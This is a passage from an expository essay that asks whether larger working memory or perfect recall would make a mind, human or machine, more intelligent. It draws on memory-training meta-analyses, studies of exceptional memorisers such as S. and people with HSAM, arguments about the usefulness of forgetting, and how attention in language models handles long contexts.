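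The untrained people had just waited between the two tests. People who have spent weeks on a demanding program may expect to improve and therefore try harder, so later experimenters gave the comparison group something to practice as well. Hagemann and colleagues review two of these experiments. Weng-Tink Chooi and Lee Thompson had some people practice a version of n-back that never got harder. After 20 days, people on the adaptive version were 44% better at n-back, but they had improved no more than the comparison groups on matrix problems or on a different working-memory test. Thomas Redick and colleagues compared n-back with training in visual search. Both groups improved at what they practiced, but neither showed a reliable gain on eight tests of fluid intelligence, and the n-back group's scores fell slightly on six of them.

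Jaeggi's time limits may also have contributed to her result. Her participants had only 10 or 11 minutes for 18 matrix problems. Scientific American suggests, based on Chuderski's findings, that a test this rushed largely measures working memory, so people could improve on it without reasoning any better.

In 2016 Monica Melby-Lervåg and colleagues combined 87 studies of working-memory training. They measured gains in standard deviations, a unit for how widely people's scores are spread, which equals 15 points on an IQ test. Compared with groups that practiced something else, trained people gained about 0.8 on the practiced tasks. They gained about 0.3 on other working-memory tests, and psychologists call this kind of improvement on similar tasks near transfer. Improvement on quite different tasks is called far transfer, and the average gain on reading, arithmetic and tests of verbal and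 nonverbal ability was below 0.1.

The measured benefit of memory training depends heavily on the comparison group. *Working memory training in healthy young adults*, which reports a trial that found no benefit, cites a meta-analysis in which n-back training raised intelligence scores by 0.44 standard deviations compared with doing nothing, but by only 0.06 compared with doing some other activity. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, pooled the results of many meta-analyses, covering nearly 22,000 people who had trained with memory tasks, video games, music, chess or exercise games. The average far transfer, or improvement on tasks unlike the training, was 0.12 standard deviations. It fell to zero when they counted only studies with active comparison groups and corrected for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. They conclude that far transfer does not exist. Not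 everyone in the field agrees, and they wrote partly in reply to an optimistic article by 48 training researchers.

This is strong evidence that a few weeks of practice does not make people more intelligent. It is weaker evidence about what a larger working memory would do, because the training may have taught people tricks for particular tasks. S.F., the runner who learned to repeat 79 digits, could still repeat only about six letters. His working memory had not grown tenfold, so his case does not show whether a working memory that large would be useful.

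The gain of 0.3 on other working-memory tests complicates this explanation. If it was a real gain in capacity, and capacity affects fluid intelligence as strongly as the correlation of .72 suggests, intelligence should have risen by 0.3 × 0.72, or about 0.2 standard deviations. The meta-analyses included enough people to detect an effect of that size but did not find one. Either the gain was not in capacity, or capacity affects intelligence less than the correlation suggests.

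Another way to test for a causal effect is to occupy part of a person's working memory and see whether reasoning gets worse. In 1974 Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch found that people judged sentences such as "A is not preceded by B" more slowly while repeating a six-digit number. Hagemann and colleagues gave 60 people difficult matrix problems along with one of four secondary tasks. Scores fell when the secondary task occupied the part of working memory that controls attention, and this manipulation explained 15% of the differences in scores. In a second experiment, the same secondary tasks explained 40% of the differences in scores on working-memory tests. Hagemann and colleagues conclude that working memory affects performance on intelligence tests, but other factors must also contribute.

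These experiments are the best evidence that the link is causal. But they show the harm from reducing capacity, and increasing it might bring a smaller benefit or none.

### Working memory in skilled work

Matrix problems are meant to be unfamiliar, but people rarely face unfamiliar problems at work. Conway and colleagues note that working memory matters most when people cannot use prior knowledge, and less when they can rely on skills and strategies. Working memory might therefore stop mattering once someone knows enough.

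In 2010, Elizabeth Meinz and David Hambrick measured the working memory of 57 pianists and asked them to play pieces they had not seen before. The pianists' deliberate practice ranged from a few hundred hours to more than 30,000. Practice explained about 45% of the differences in how well they played, and working memory explained about 7% more. The advantage from working memory was no smaller among the most practiced pianists. Meinz and Hambrick suggested that a larger working memory might let a pianist read further ahead while playing.

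The proportion that each factor explains depends on how much it varies among the people in the study, so this result doesn't mean that practice is six times as important as working memory. Practice varied about a hundredfold in this group, while adults' working memories differ by perhaps a factor of three. In a study of only concert pianists, who have all practiced for many thousands of hours, practice would probably explain much less.

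Other studies have produced conflicting results on whether expertise removes the need for raw ability. In 2002, Hambrick and Engle played people commentaries on invented baseball games and then tested what they remembered. Knowledge of baseball mattered most by far, but a larger working memory still helped people who knew the game well. In a 2012 study of geologists mapping bedrock, Hambrick and other colleagues found that spatial ability helped people who knew little geology but made almost no difference to those who knew a lot. Either result might apply to an experienced contract lawyer. If she is like the pianists, a larger working memory would help her find more conflicts, but her years of practice have probably helped far more.

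### Small differences in capacity between species

Human adults differ too little in capacity to show what a very large change would do, but comparisons with other animals cover a wider range. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (2024), Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that humans surpass other primates because of a general increase in how much information they can store and pass between memory, attention and learning. Most rival theories credit a special adaptation, such as one for grammar or for understanding other minds.

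Part of Cantlon and Piantadosi's evidence is that humans do better even on simple tasks that evolution is unlikely to have specially prepared them for. In one such task, the learner picks the odd one out of three wooden objects. Monkeys needed about 3,500 trials to reach 90% accuracy, chimpanzees about 2,200, children aged three to five about 200, and six-year-olds about 100. In another study, researchers raised a child and a bonobo with similar exposure to language. The bonobo could follow "Put the ball on the pine needles" and understood the difference between water in the coke and coke in the water. But he had trouble with requests for two things at once, such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly". Cantlon and Piantadosi take this as a sign that he couldn't keep enough items in mind, not that he lacked grammar.

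Their explanation of how a small difference could have such large effects is partly mathematical. Some patterns do not exist in short sequences. A repeating pair is visible in ABAB but not in AB or ABA, so a learner who can hold only three items will never discover the rule. They tested this with a computer model that looks for the shortest program capable of producing a sequence. For "abbabbabb" it can use the instruction "repeat abb three times". If no program is shorter than the sequence, there is no pattern to find, and even an ideal learner can only memorize it. The model could find almost no patterns with a memory of fewer than four or five items, but with slightly more it began to find rules that also applied to longer sequences.

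They also cite results from the theory of computation. A computer needs very little memory to check whether a string alternates between A and B, because it only has to remember the last letter. Patterns that a machine can check with a fixed amount of memory, however long the string, are called regular. Checking that a string has some number of As followed by the same number of Bs is harder, because the machine has to count. For a string of a million letters, the counter needs 19 bits.

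A computer whose memory grows more slowly than log(log *n*), where *n* is the length of the input, can recognize only regular patterns, so it cannot handle the nested structures of human language. For an input of a million letters, log(log *n*) is only between four and five, using logarithms to base 2. By the space hierarchy theorem, computers with sufficiently more memory for an input of a given length can always solve some problems that computers with less cannot. Many other changes to a computer's design, such as adding a second tape to write on, do not extend what it can solve in principle.

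This is the most serious support so far for the premise that lifting memory limits increases intelligence. It makes Bostrom's suggestion about intuitive grasp more plausible, because a mind with too little memory cannot find some patterns, however well it uses that memory. Cantlon and Piantadosi believe that some rules are too long or complex for humans as well. One of their examples is the sentence "The senator the chef the mouse saw attacked laughed", which is grammatical but hard for most people to follow.

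The mathematics does not fully support the argument about AI. The space hierarchy theorem guarantees that more memory makes some further problems solvable, but these may not be problems anyone cares about. The theorems also concern how memory grows as inputs get longer, so they apply to brains of fixed size only by analogy. In the computer model, the threshold lies at four or five items, about as many as human adults can already hold. A jump in ability between three items and five does not show that increasing memory from five items to five thousand would produce another.

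Humans also differ from other species in more than memory, since they have language, schooling and writing. Chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different" can solve problems about relations between relations that other chimpanzees usually fail, so some of the human advantage may come from symbols. Cantlon and Piantadosi reply that humans could learn so many symbols only because they had the capacity, and that capacity and language then increased each other. They acknowledge that researchers still need to test whether the effect is causal.

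### The chimpanzee who seemed to beat students

A chimpanzee called Ayumu seemed to be an exception to human superiority. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa, at Kyoto University, showed him numerals scattered over a touchscreen. White squares then covered the numerals, and he had to touch the squares in the order of the numbers they hid. When five numerals were visible for about a fifth of a second, Ayumu was right on roughly 80% of trials, compared with roughly 40% for university students.

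Ayumu had practiced far more than the students. In 2009, Alan Silberberg and David Kearns reported that two people matched him after extensive practice. Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson got a similar result the next year. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe chimpanzees that trained on the numeral task for a year, at 200 trials a week. On a later test with six numerals, the chimpanzees were right 65% of the time and humans 80%. In a game of finding matching pairs of cards, chimpanzees could keep track of fewer than four cards, while humans could keep track of twelve.

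So Ayumu probably did not have a better working memory than people. Even if he had, that would be a reason to doubt that memory for a brief display helps much with reasoning, since he did not out-think the students at anything else.

### From four items to four thousand

The correlations between working memory and intelligence among people come from a narrow range of memory capacities. Adults in Cowan's headphone experiment could hold between about two and six digits, whereas a machine might hold thousands of times as much. A range of a few items is too narrow to show how the trend would continue at that scale.

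On a hypothetical scale of reasoning ability with equal units, people who can hold four items in working memory score 10 points more than people who can hold three. If every further item adds another 10 points, a mind that holds 4,000 items scores about 40,000 points more than a person who holds four. If each doubling adds a fixed amount instead, it scores about 240 points more. If each item adds 10 points up to eight items and nothing after that, it scores 40 points more. Between three items and five, the predicted gains differ by only two or three points, which ordinary variation among people would easily hide.

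No scale measures intelligence in absolute terms. IQ scores only rank people against each other, so a correlation between working memory and IQ doesn't show how much more a person with a larger working memory can do. People with larger working memories also tend to control their attention better and process information faster, and adding storage to a machine does not automatically improve either.

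The narrow range of working memory among people is a problem for skeptics too. Even if working memory and intelligence were unrelated within that range, a thousandfold increase could still matter, because a new ability might appear at a level no human has reached. A researcher who had studied only chimpanzees, and found that those with slightly better memories were slightly better with tools, would have had no reason to predict that humans could do algebra.

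## Would remembering everything help, or is forgetting useful?

Forgetting can be useful, mostly because it keeps unimportant information out of the way, but a machine can do that without deleting anything. Arguments for forgetting often confuse the claim that deleting information helps with the claim that ranking or ignoring it helps. A law firm can clear its desks by shredding old contracts or by moving them to the basement, but it can answer a question about a deal from 2009 only if it kept the files. If the only benefit of forgetting is keeping unimportant information out of the way, the argument doesn't count against a system that keeps everything.

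A few people forget unusually little, at least in some respects, and psychologists have tested how well they think.

### Luria's patient S.

Solomon Shereshevsky, known as S., was a Moscow newspaper reporter whose editor noticed that he never took notes. The editor sent him to the psychologist Alexander Luria, who studied him for almost thirty years. In *A Small Book About a Big (Vast) Memory*, Luria describes reading him lists of 30, 50 and then 70 words or numbers. S. could repeat them forwards or backwards, as long as Luria paused for two or three seconds between items. He learned a table of 50 numbers in about three minutes. When Luria asked for some of the lists without warning 15 or 16 years later, S. still knew them.

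S. had synesthesia, in which one sense sets off sensations in another, so words came with colors, tastes and textures. He turned each word into a picture and placed the pictures along a street he knew. To recall the list, he walked down the street in his mind. When he left out a word, he had usually put its picture somewhere hard to see. He once missed an egg he had placed against a white wall.

This memory sometimes helped him think. Luria says in *The Making of Mind* that S. handled a problem better and faster than other people when he could picture all the facts, and that he often spotted contradictions in stories that the writers had missed. The lawyer with the 500-page contract also needs to spot contradictions.

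But the pictures also got in his way. S. once read that a man was leaning against a tree, and imagined him near a wood. The sentence went on to say that the man was looking into a shop window, so S. had to start again. When someone read to him quickly, the images collided and he lost the meaning. He struggled with words like "infinity" because he understood only what he could picture. In his 1968 book about S., Luria describes a table of numbers with the rows 1234, 2345, 3456 and 4567. S. memorized it with his usual effort, without noticing the pattern.

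S. later performed as a professional memory artist, and tables of numbers from earlier shows kept reappearing on his mental blackboard. He tried writing the numbers down and burning the paper, which didn't work. One evening he realized that a table would not appear unless he wanted it to, and after that he could keep the old ones away. Luria could not explain this. It sounds more like learning to ignore the numbers than deleting them.

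One man with synesthesia can't establish that a perfect memory makes abstract thought difficult. His trouble with the man and the tree came from images the sentence had just produced, not from anything he had failed to forget. Someone with equally vivid images and an ordinary memory might have had the same trouble. His memory also depended partly on technique. A 2017 *New Yorker* article by Reed Johnson, which readers discuss in *The Mystery of Solomon Shereshevsky*, reports that he could be forgetful and practiced for hours a day.

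S. did not gain a decisive advantage over other people. *Solomon V. Shereshevsky* (Mecacci, 2013) lists his later jobs as broker, vaudeville actor, herbal therapist and, apparently, taxi driver.

### People who remember most days of their lives

In 2006 Elizabeth Parker, Larry Cahill and James McGaugh described a woman they called AJ, who could say what she had done on almost any date since her childhood. Researchers now call this highly superior autobiographical memory, or HSAM. People with HSAM don't generally use techniques like S.'s mental street, and they say the memories just come to them. *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Convertino and colleagues, 2024) reviews 20 studies and reports that researchers have identified almost a hundred more cases since AJ.

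LePort, Mattfeld and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral and neuroanatomical investigation of Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)*, screened 115 people who believed they had the ability and studied eleven of them in detail, including AJ. In one test, participants were given ten random dates from their lives since the age of fifteen, and for each had to name the day of the week, a public event from around that time and something they had done that day. The eleven scored 85% on average. The comparison group scored 8%, and named the right weekday about as often as by guessing.

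The same eleven people were much less exceptional on laboratory memory tests. They recalled a story and matched names to faces better than the comparison group, but were not reliably better at repeating digits, learning pairs of words or drawing a design from memory.

People with highly superior autobiographical memory (HSAM) do forget, but more slowly than other people. LePort, Stark and colleagues (2016), in *Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory*, asked 27 people with HSAM and 20 others to describe each day of particular weeks. Both groups remembered about the same number of details from the past week. The HSAM group remembered far more from a month, a year and ten years earlier, though still less than from the past week.

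Remembering more also doesn't protect people with HSAM from remembering things that never happened. In *False memories in highly superior autobiographical memory individuals*, Patihis, Frenda and colleagues (2013) gave 20 people with HSAM and 38 others several tests that tend to produce false memories. In one, people study lists of related words and later say which words they saw. Many also "recognize" a closely related word that was never on the list. In another, people look at photographs of a crime and then read an account of it with six details changed. Patihis and colleagues also told participants, falsely, that film existed of United 93 crashing in Pennsylvania on September 11, 2001, and asked whether they had seen it.

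| Test | People with HSAM | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random dates, total score | 85% | 8% |
| Repeating digits forwards, points | 11.9 | 10.8 |
| "Recognized" related words that were not on the list | 70% | 71% |
| False details accepted, out of six | 2.65 | 1.92 |
| Said they had seen the nonexistent film | 20% | 29% |

In the last four rows, the only statistically significant difference was in false details, where people with HSAM did worse. Patihis and colleagues conclude that people with HSAM rebuild their memories from fragments when they recall them, as everyone does. A machine with a verbatim record would not have this problem as long as it consulted the record.

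According to Talbot and colleagues, people with HSAM generally have normal intelligence, and groups of them did about as well as other people on tests of creative and critical thinking. So remembering one's life in great detail does not seem to make a person much more or less intelligent.

That is only weak evidence about a machine that forgets nothing. People with HSAM remember what they did on a Tuesday in 1994, which is rarely useful for solving problems, and they don't retain textbooks or contracts as well. Their working memories seem to be about average. Many intelligence tests cover vocabulary and general knowledge, but not the specialist knowledge that a machine with a perfect memory could build up. The participants volunteered because of their memories, and many have obsessive tendencies. Habitually going over the past may be part of why they remember it. The groups are also small,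 and a study with eleven participants, or even twenty, could easily miss a moderate difference in reasoning.

### Funes and the problem of abstraction

Jorge Luis Borges imagined a more extreme case in his 1942 story about Ireneo Funes, who falls off a horse and from then on remembers everything. It bothers Funes that a dog seen from the side at 3:14 has the same name as the dog seen from the front at 3:15. The narrator suspects that Funes could not think very well, because to think is "to forget a difference, to generalize, to abstract" (quoted in *Memory*). *Borges and the art of forgetting* (Ohri, Gill and Saini, 2021) quotes another version, "ignore (or forget) differences".

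A person can ignore details without forgetting them. To use the word "dog", they have to ignore the angle and time of day at which they saw a particular dog, but they can still remember both. Similarly, a biologist who assigns a thousand beetles to one species keeps all the specimens, and may need them later if the species turns out to be two.

Deletion may not be necessary. If a forgetful mind reaches a good conclusion from the few facts it has kept, a mind that has kept everything could reach the same conclusion by using only those facts. Deleting the rest can improve its thinking only if ignoring them takes a lot of effort or is unreliable, as it was for S., who for years could not stop the old tables from appearing.

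AJ may be another. Ohri and colleagues note that, like Funes, she had difficulty with abstraction, and Talbot and colleagues report that she did poorly on a card-sorting test in which the rule keeps changing. But other people with HSAM have done normally on tests of mental control, so the weakness may have been particular to AJ. *Altered brain activity during active forgetting in highly superior autobiographical memory* describes an experiment in which 12 people with HSAM and 30 others saw words, each followed by an instruction to remember or forget it. Both groups later recognized fewer of the words they had been told to forget, by about the same amount. Brain scans showed more activity in the HSAM group, so forgetting may have taken them more effort. *Exploring Inhibitory Control Processes in Highly Superior Autobiographical Memory (HSAM)* (Talbot, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) suggests that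 people with HSAM avoid being flooded by memories because they are unusually good at suppressing them.

How easily a machine can ignore stored information depends on where it is stored. A machine with an external archive can leave a file unopened. Ignoring information is harder when it is all in the context window, because any of the text can affect the next word, and language models lose accuracy when irrelevant passages appear alongside the one they need. A machine that has permanently stored everything in its weights has no separate file to leave unopened. The case for deletion is therefore strongest for that machine and weakest for the one with an archive.

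### Forgetting what is unlikely to be needed

John Anderson and Lael Schooler, psychologists at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 1991 that human forgetting is well matched to the world. To study how the chance of needing information depends on how long ago it last came up, they looked at words in *New York Times* headlines, words that parents said to young children, and the senders of Anderson's own email. In all three, the chance that an item would turn up on a given day fell steeply in the first days after its last appearance and then more and more slowly. In memory experiments, people's recall declines in roughly the same pattern.

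The curve is roughly a power function, so each tenfold increase in the delay divides the odds by the same number. If a name in yesterday's headlines had odds of 1 to 5 of appearing today, and the odds were inversely proportional to the delay, they would be 1 to 50 after ten days and 1 to 500 after a hundred. Most of the fall happens early, as most forgetting does. Items that had come up often were also more likely to come up again, just as people remember better what they have practiced more.

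If this is right, forgetting is less of a defect than it looks. A memory that brings up yesterday's client before a client from 2009 will usually save time. But it's an argument for ranking. In Anderson's theory, a mind considers its memories in order of how likely they are to be useful, and stops when looking further is no longer worth the effort. With p for the probability that the next memory is the one needed, G for the value of finding it and C for the cost of checking it, the mind should go on while

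**p × G > C**

Suppose finding the right clause is worth $100. A lawyer whose time makes each check cost $1 should stop when the chance that the next clause is the right one falls below 1%. A machine that can check a clause for a cent should continue until that chance falls below 0.01%. Cheaper search therefore makes it worth checking less likely clauses, which is possible only if they were kept. Deleting an item makes sense only if it is so unlikely to matter that it isn't worth the cost of storage, and text is cheap to store.

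Past use also predicts future need only on average. The notice clause on page 40 may not come up again for hundreds of pages and then decide the case. Such a clause is harder to recall because it was mentioned only once, some time ago, so a lawyer who relies on memory misses the conflict.

The match Anderson and Schooler found between memory and the environment might also be partly a coincidence. Many processes produce curves that fall quickly and then slowly, and memories could fade like that for purely physical reasons. They also found that frequency has similar effects in both, which makes a coincidence less likely but doesn't rule it out.

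### Forgetting as protection against overfitting

In 2017 the neuroscientists Blake Richards and Paul Frankland argued that memory exists to support good decisions, and that keeping information is only a means to that end. In their view, forgetting helps by weakening outdated memories and preventing something like overfitting.

Overfitting means learning the accidents of particular examples along with the pattern they share. Suppose a firm plots how long it took to negotiate ten contracts against the length of each contract. Longer contracts generally take longer to negotiate, but accidents such as an illness or a holiday also affected each negotiation. A straight line through the ten points misses most of them slightly and gives a sensible estimate for the next contract. A curve with ten adjustable numbers can pass through every point exactly, but it does this by bending to fit the illness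 and the holiday, so it may predict that the eleventh contract will take two years to negotiate, or minus three weeks.

A standard remedy is to penalize the model for large weights during training. Instead of minimizing only its errors, training minimizes

**errors on the examples + λ × (sum of the squared weights)**

where λ is a number that sets how strong the penalty is. In practice, every weight shrinks a little at each step, and stays large only if many examples keep pushing it up. Machine-learning engineers call this weight decay. Richards and Frankland compare it to the gradual weakening of connections between brain cells. What recurs gets reinforced, and the details of single events fade.

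The comparison is good, but weight decay acts on the model, not on the records. The firm that fits a straight line still has its ten data points. If it threw away half of them, overfitting would get worse, because a curve with five adjustable numbers could fit the rest exactly. Statisticians usually fight overfitting by collecting more data. Memorizing examples also doesn't always prevent a model from generalizing. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) cites a well-known finding that deep neural networks can memorize arbitrary labels and still generalize.

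Richards and Frankland's case for forgetting is stronger when a system stores what it learns in the same place it uses to make predictions, as a brain does in its connections and a language model does in its weights. Weakening the trace of one odd contract may then be the only practical way to stop it from distorting judgments about others. Andrej Karpathy has a similar worry, and has proposed removing much of the knowledge from language models so that they rely more on reasoning. But a system can learn general patterns in its weights, with some decay, and also keep the original contracts in an archive.

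The argument about outdated memories has experimental support. In one study from Frankland's laboratory, mice learned where to find a platform hidden under water. Treatments that increased the growth of new brain cells made the mice forget that location and learn a new one faster. But a mouse can't label a memory as out of date. A firm can keep its 2019 price list next to the current one without confusion because both are dated, and it will need the old one if a customer disputes a 2019 invoice. Keeping old versions does harm when the labels are missing or the system fails to check them.

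### Whether children learn language better because they remember less

The psychologist Elissa Newport found that deaf people who began learning American Sign Language as small children used its grammar more accurately than those who began after the age of twelve, even after decades of daily use. This is odd, since adults have better memories and learn most other things faster. In 1990 Newport proposed that children do better because they take in less, an idea that became known as "less is more".

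Part of her explanation is that a learner who retains less has fewer possibilities to consider. Suppose a sign has three parts and describes a scene with three features, such as what moved, how and where. A learner who retains the whole sign and scene has to consider which combination of parts goes with which combination of features. Three parts form seven combinations, and so do three features, which makes 49 possible pairings. A learner who can retain only one part and one feature at a time has nine. If the language expresses each feature with its own part, the child is more likely to discover this, while the adult may memorize the sign as a whole and never analyze its parts.

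Three years later Jeffrey Elman seemed to confirm the idea with a small neural network trained to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial, English-like grammar. In "The dogs that the boy sees run", the network has to match "run" with "dogs" across the words in between. It failed when Elman trained it on the full mixture of sentences from the start, but succeeded when he gave it simple sentences first. It also succeeded on the full mixture when he wiped its memory every few words at first and gradually lengthened the interval.

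Douglas Rohde and David Plaut ran similar simulations in 1999 and got the opposite result. Their networks learned well from complex sentences without any early restriction. When they made the language more like English, by adding limits on which nouns go with which verbs, starting with simple sentences or a short memory made learning worse. A network learns relations between neighboring words first because those are easier, so longer sentences don't need to be held back. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's networks had failed because of technical choices in the training.

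Large language models are further evidence against the idea, because they become fluent from ordinary, unsimplified text. But they read far more text than any child hears, so a limited memory might still help a learner with little data. Newport's observation about signers also needs an explanation, even if hers is wrong. Late learners differ from infants in other ways, including brain maturity and what they have already learned.

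Even if Elman had been right, his result would not be a reason to build a machine that forgets. His network needed a short memory only at the start of training and ended with a longer one. An engineer could copy this by controlling a system's input early in training, without deleting any of the text.

### Small samples and correlations

Yaakov Kareev, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, argued that a small working memory helps people notice that two things go together. People judge such patterns from the handful of cases they can hold in mind. When two things are strongly correlated, most small samples make the correlation look even stronger than it is, and Kareev calculated that samples of about seven are especially likely to do this. A person who considers seven cases might therefore notice a pattern that someone with more data would overlook.

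Suppose a lawyer suspects that contracts with a vague delivery clause end in disputes. Half of all contracts have the clause. If the pattern is real, 80% of contracts fit it, meaning they have both the clause and a dispute, or neither. This is a correlation of .6. If there is no pattern, half of them fit by chance. The lawyer remembers seven contracts and believes in the pattern if at least six fit. A colleague with a database of 28 contracts requires the same proportion, at least 24.

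| Contracts and standard | Chance of noticing a real pattern | Chance of seeing a pattern that isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| 7 contracts, at least 6 fit | 58% | 6% |
| 28 contracts, at least 24 fit | 31% | 0.01% |
| 28 contracts, at least 20 fit | 91% | 2% |

The first two rows show the advantage Kareev had in mind. The lawyer with seven contracts is almost twice as likely to notice the real pattern as the colleague with 28.

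Peter Juslin and Henrik Olsson replied in 2005 that this leaves out false alarms. The lawyer with seven contracts also sees many more patterns that don't exist. If only one in twenty of the patterns she suspects is real, about two thirds of those she comes to believe in will be false. Her colleague can find more of the real patterns and still raise fewer false alarms by relaxing the standard. The last row shows that with 28 contracts and a requirement of 20, the colleague finds nearly all the real patterns and raises fewer than a third as many false alarms as the lawyer.

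Kareev defended the effect in a reply published the same year. Small samples may be an advantage when missing a pattern is much worse than imagining one. For example, an animal loses little by wrongly avoiding a harmless berry. Small samples may also help when a person has to act early and can't adjust the standard of evidence. But a system with 28 records can look at only seven of them, or act as soon as it has seen seven, so this argument is not a reason to delete the other 21.

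### When learning requires memorization

The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved that, for some kinds of data, a learner has to memorize individual examples to be as accurate as possible. His paper *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) counts an example's label as memorized if a model gives that label after training on all the data, but probably would not if that example were left out.

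The result applies to data with a long tail, where a few types of case are common and a great many are rare. Contracts are probably like this. Most are leases, sales and employment agreements, but there are thousands of odd types, such as a license to film in a cathedral. Many of the odd types appear exactly once in any training set. The learner can't tell from one example whether the type will recur, and it can't work out the right answer from other contracts, because there are no others like it. If it doesn't memorize the example, it will have to guess if the type comes up again.

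Feldman's theorem says how much this costs. Let τ be the average share of future cases that belong to a type that has appeared exactly once in training. Then

**extra error ≥ τ × (number of one-off examples the model gets wrong)**

where the extra error is measured against the best possible learner. Suppose a firm trains a model on 10,000 contracts, of which 2,000 are the only example of their type, and each such type makes up on average one in 20,000 future contracts. A model that has smoothed over the oddities and gets all 2,000 wrong will misjudge at least 2,000 × 1/20,000, or 10%, more of the future contracts than it needed to. Each odd type hardly matters, but together they matter a lot. If the one-off types almost never recurred, τ would be close to zero and the firm could ignore them safely.

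Deletion can remove useful information. A rule that discards anything seen only once would discard the filming license. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, points out that models tend to memorize all rare examples, and that useless or mislabeled ones look the same as those that later help with a new case. If nobody can tell them apart in advance, a learner has to keep both.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* argues that memorizing rare examples can also help a model handle new cases that combine their features, such as a contract that is both a filming license and a charitable donation. That would bring memorization a little closer to reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

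Feldman's theorem doesn't apply to everything. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) warns that memorizing can lower accuracy when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory applies to more typical data sets. The theorem also assumes that future cases come from the same mixture of types as the training data. It shows that a learner with a better memory will recognize more rare cases, which is an advantage in crystallized intelligence, but not that the learner will do better on a type of problem nobody has met before.

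Weight decay and memorization can both be useful in the same system, because common types of examples need smoothing and one-off examples need exact storage. Whether it is better to smooth an example or store it exactly depends on how many others resemble it.

### Intelligence shaped by limits

A broader argument for human limits is that they made human intelligence what it is. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) traces many familiar features of human intelligence to limits on time, computation and communication. Because people live for only a few decades, they have to learn quickly from few examples. Limited computation forces them to break problems into parts. And because they can't copy the contents of one brain into another, they rely on teaching, language and a culture that builds on itself over generations.

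If Griffiths is right, a machine without these limits might never develop the same habits. A system that can read a million contracts has less need to learn from three. This might explain why language models need so much more text than children. However, engineers could deliberately train them on tasks that allow only a few examples.

But this is an account of why human minds work the way they do, and it doesn't follow that the limits still help. A person who grew up poor may have learned to be careful with money, and would still be better off with more of it. Griffiths presents the limits as the source of a kind of intelligence different from that of machines, but he doesn't argue in general that removing a limit would make a mind worse.

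Every machine has some of these limits too. There are about 41 billion ways to choose four of the contract's 1,000 clauses to compare. Even a machine that remembers every clause perfectly can't examine all of those combinations carefully, so it has to break the problem into parts and decide which clauses deserve attention, much as the lawyer does.

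## How well do language models use everything in their context?

By late 2026, the best language models could find almost any passage in a million tokens of text if the question specified what to look for. They were less reliable when the text contained many similar passages, or when they had to combine many facts without writing anything down. Most of the detailed evidence about these failures comes from small or old models. It explains why a model can still make mistakes when all the information it needs is in its context, but it doesn't reliably predict how often a new model will.

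### How attention works

A model produces text one token at a time. Earlier text affects each new token through a mechanism called attention, which works in four steps.

1. The model computes a score for every earlier token in the window. A high score means that the earlier token is a good match for the current one, and training determines what counts as a good match.
2. It raises the number *e*, about 2.72, to the power of each score.
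3. It divides each result by the total, which gives every token a weight. The weights sum to one.
4. It averages the information it has computed for the earlier tokens, with each token counting in proportion to its weight, and uses this average to work out what comes next.

If there were only three earlier tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, they would get about 67%, 24% and 9% of the weight.

A unit that carries out these steps is called an attention head. A model has many heads in each layer, and information passes through the layers in turn. Different heads give weight to different parts of the text. One might give most weight to the last mention of the same word, and another to the subject of the sentence.

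When the model reaches page 410 of the contract, every token of page 40 is still in the window and can get an attention score. Each attention head gives the model a weighted mixture of information from the whole window, whereas a lawyer could turn back and reread page 40. The mixture can be misleading if too little of the weight goes to the right words or if it includes information from similar passages.

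### Dilution in a long text

The weights have to sum to one, so in a longer text each token gets less unless the right ones stand out more. Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, gives a formula for this. If the target token scores Δ higher than each of K other tokens, then

**weight on the target = 1 / (1 + K × e^(−Δ))**

Suppose the target scores 10 higher than every other token. Each other token then gets about 1/22,000 of the target's weight. A thousand of them together get about 5% of the target's weight, but a million together get 45 times the target's weight.

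| Other tokens | Weight on the target with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for a weight of 96% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 96% | 10 |
| 200,000 (the contract) | 10% | 15 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 17 |

Dilution is serious if the lead stays the same as the text gets longer, but the lead needed to prevent it grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. A text a thousand times longer needs a lead of 17 instead of 10, and training can produce larger leads.

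In real text, the other tokens' scores vary. Most of a contract has nothing to do with notice periods and would score very low. A second notice clause, in a schedule about some other service, might score only 1 less than the right one. It would get as much weight as about 8,000 tokens that score 10 less than the right one, so a few similar passages can do more harm than a lot of irrelevant text.

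### The cost of a long context

Long windows also take a lot of computation and memory. In the standard design, each head compares every token with every earlier one, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for a text of *n* tokens. That is about 20 billion for the contract and 500 billion for a million tokens, so five times the text takes about 25 times as many comparisons. The rest of the model's computation grows only in proportion to the length. The model must also keep the results of earlier computations for every token in fast memory, and Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes the growth of this store as a "memory explosion".

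Google's engineers reduced the computing resources needed by limiting most of the attention layers in Gemma 4, a family of small open models, to nearby tokens. In most versions, five out of six layers work this way. The model as a whole still has access to its entire context, but only the sixth layer in each group can directly connect page 410 with page 40.

Cost now hardly matters for one contract. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens, so reading the contract costs $1.60. Reusing the stored computations for a further question costs about four cents. At the full rate, reading Altman's trillion tokens would cost $8 million. With standard attention, it would also take a trillion times as many comparisons as reading a million tokens.

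### Models that find the right letter and misread it

Gong, a researcher at Yale, asked why models that keep every item in their context still make human-like mistakes on N-back, the task that Jaeggi used for memory training. Gong's version uses only letters, and a letter is a match if it is the same as the one N positions earlier. People get worse as N grows. Most of the matches they wrongly report are lures, letters that match one at a nearby but wrong position. When N is two, the last letter in the series R, T, K, R is a lure because it matches the letter three back but not the T two back.

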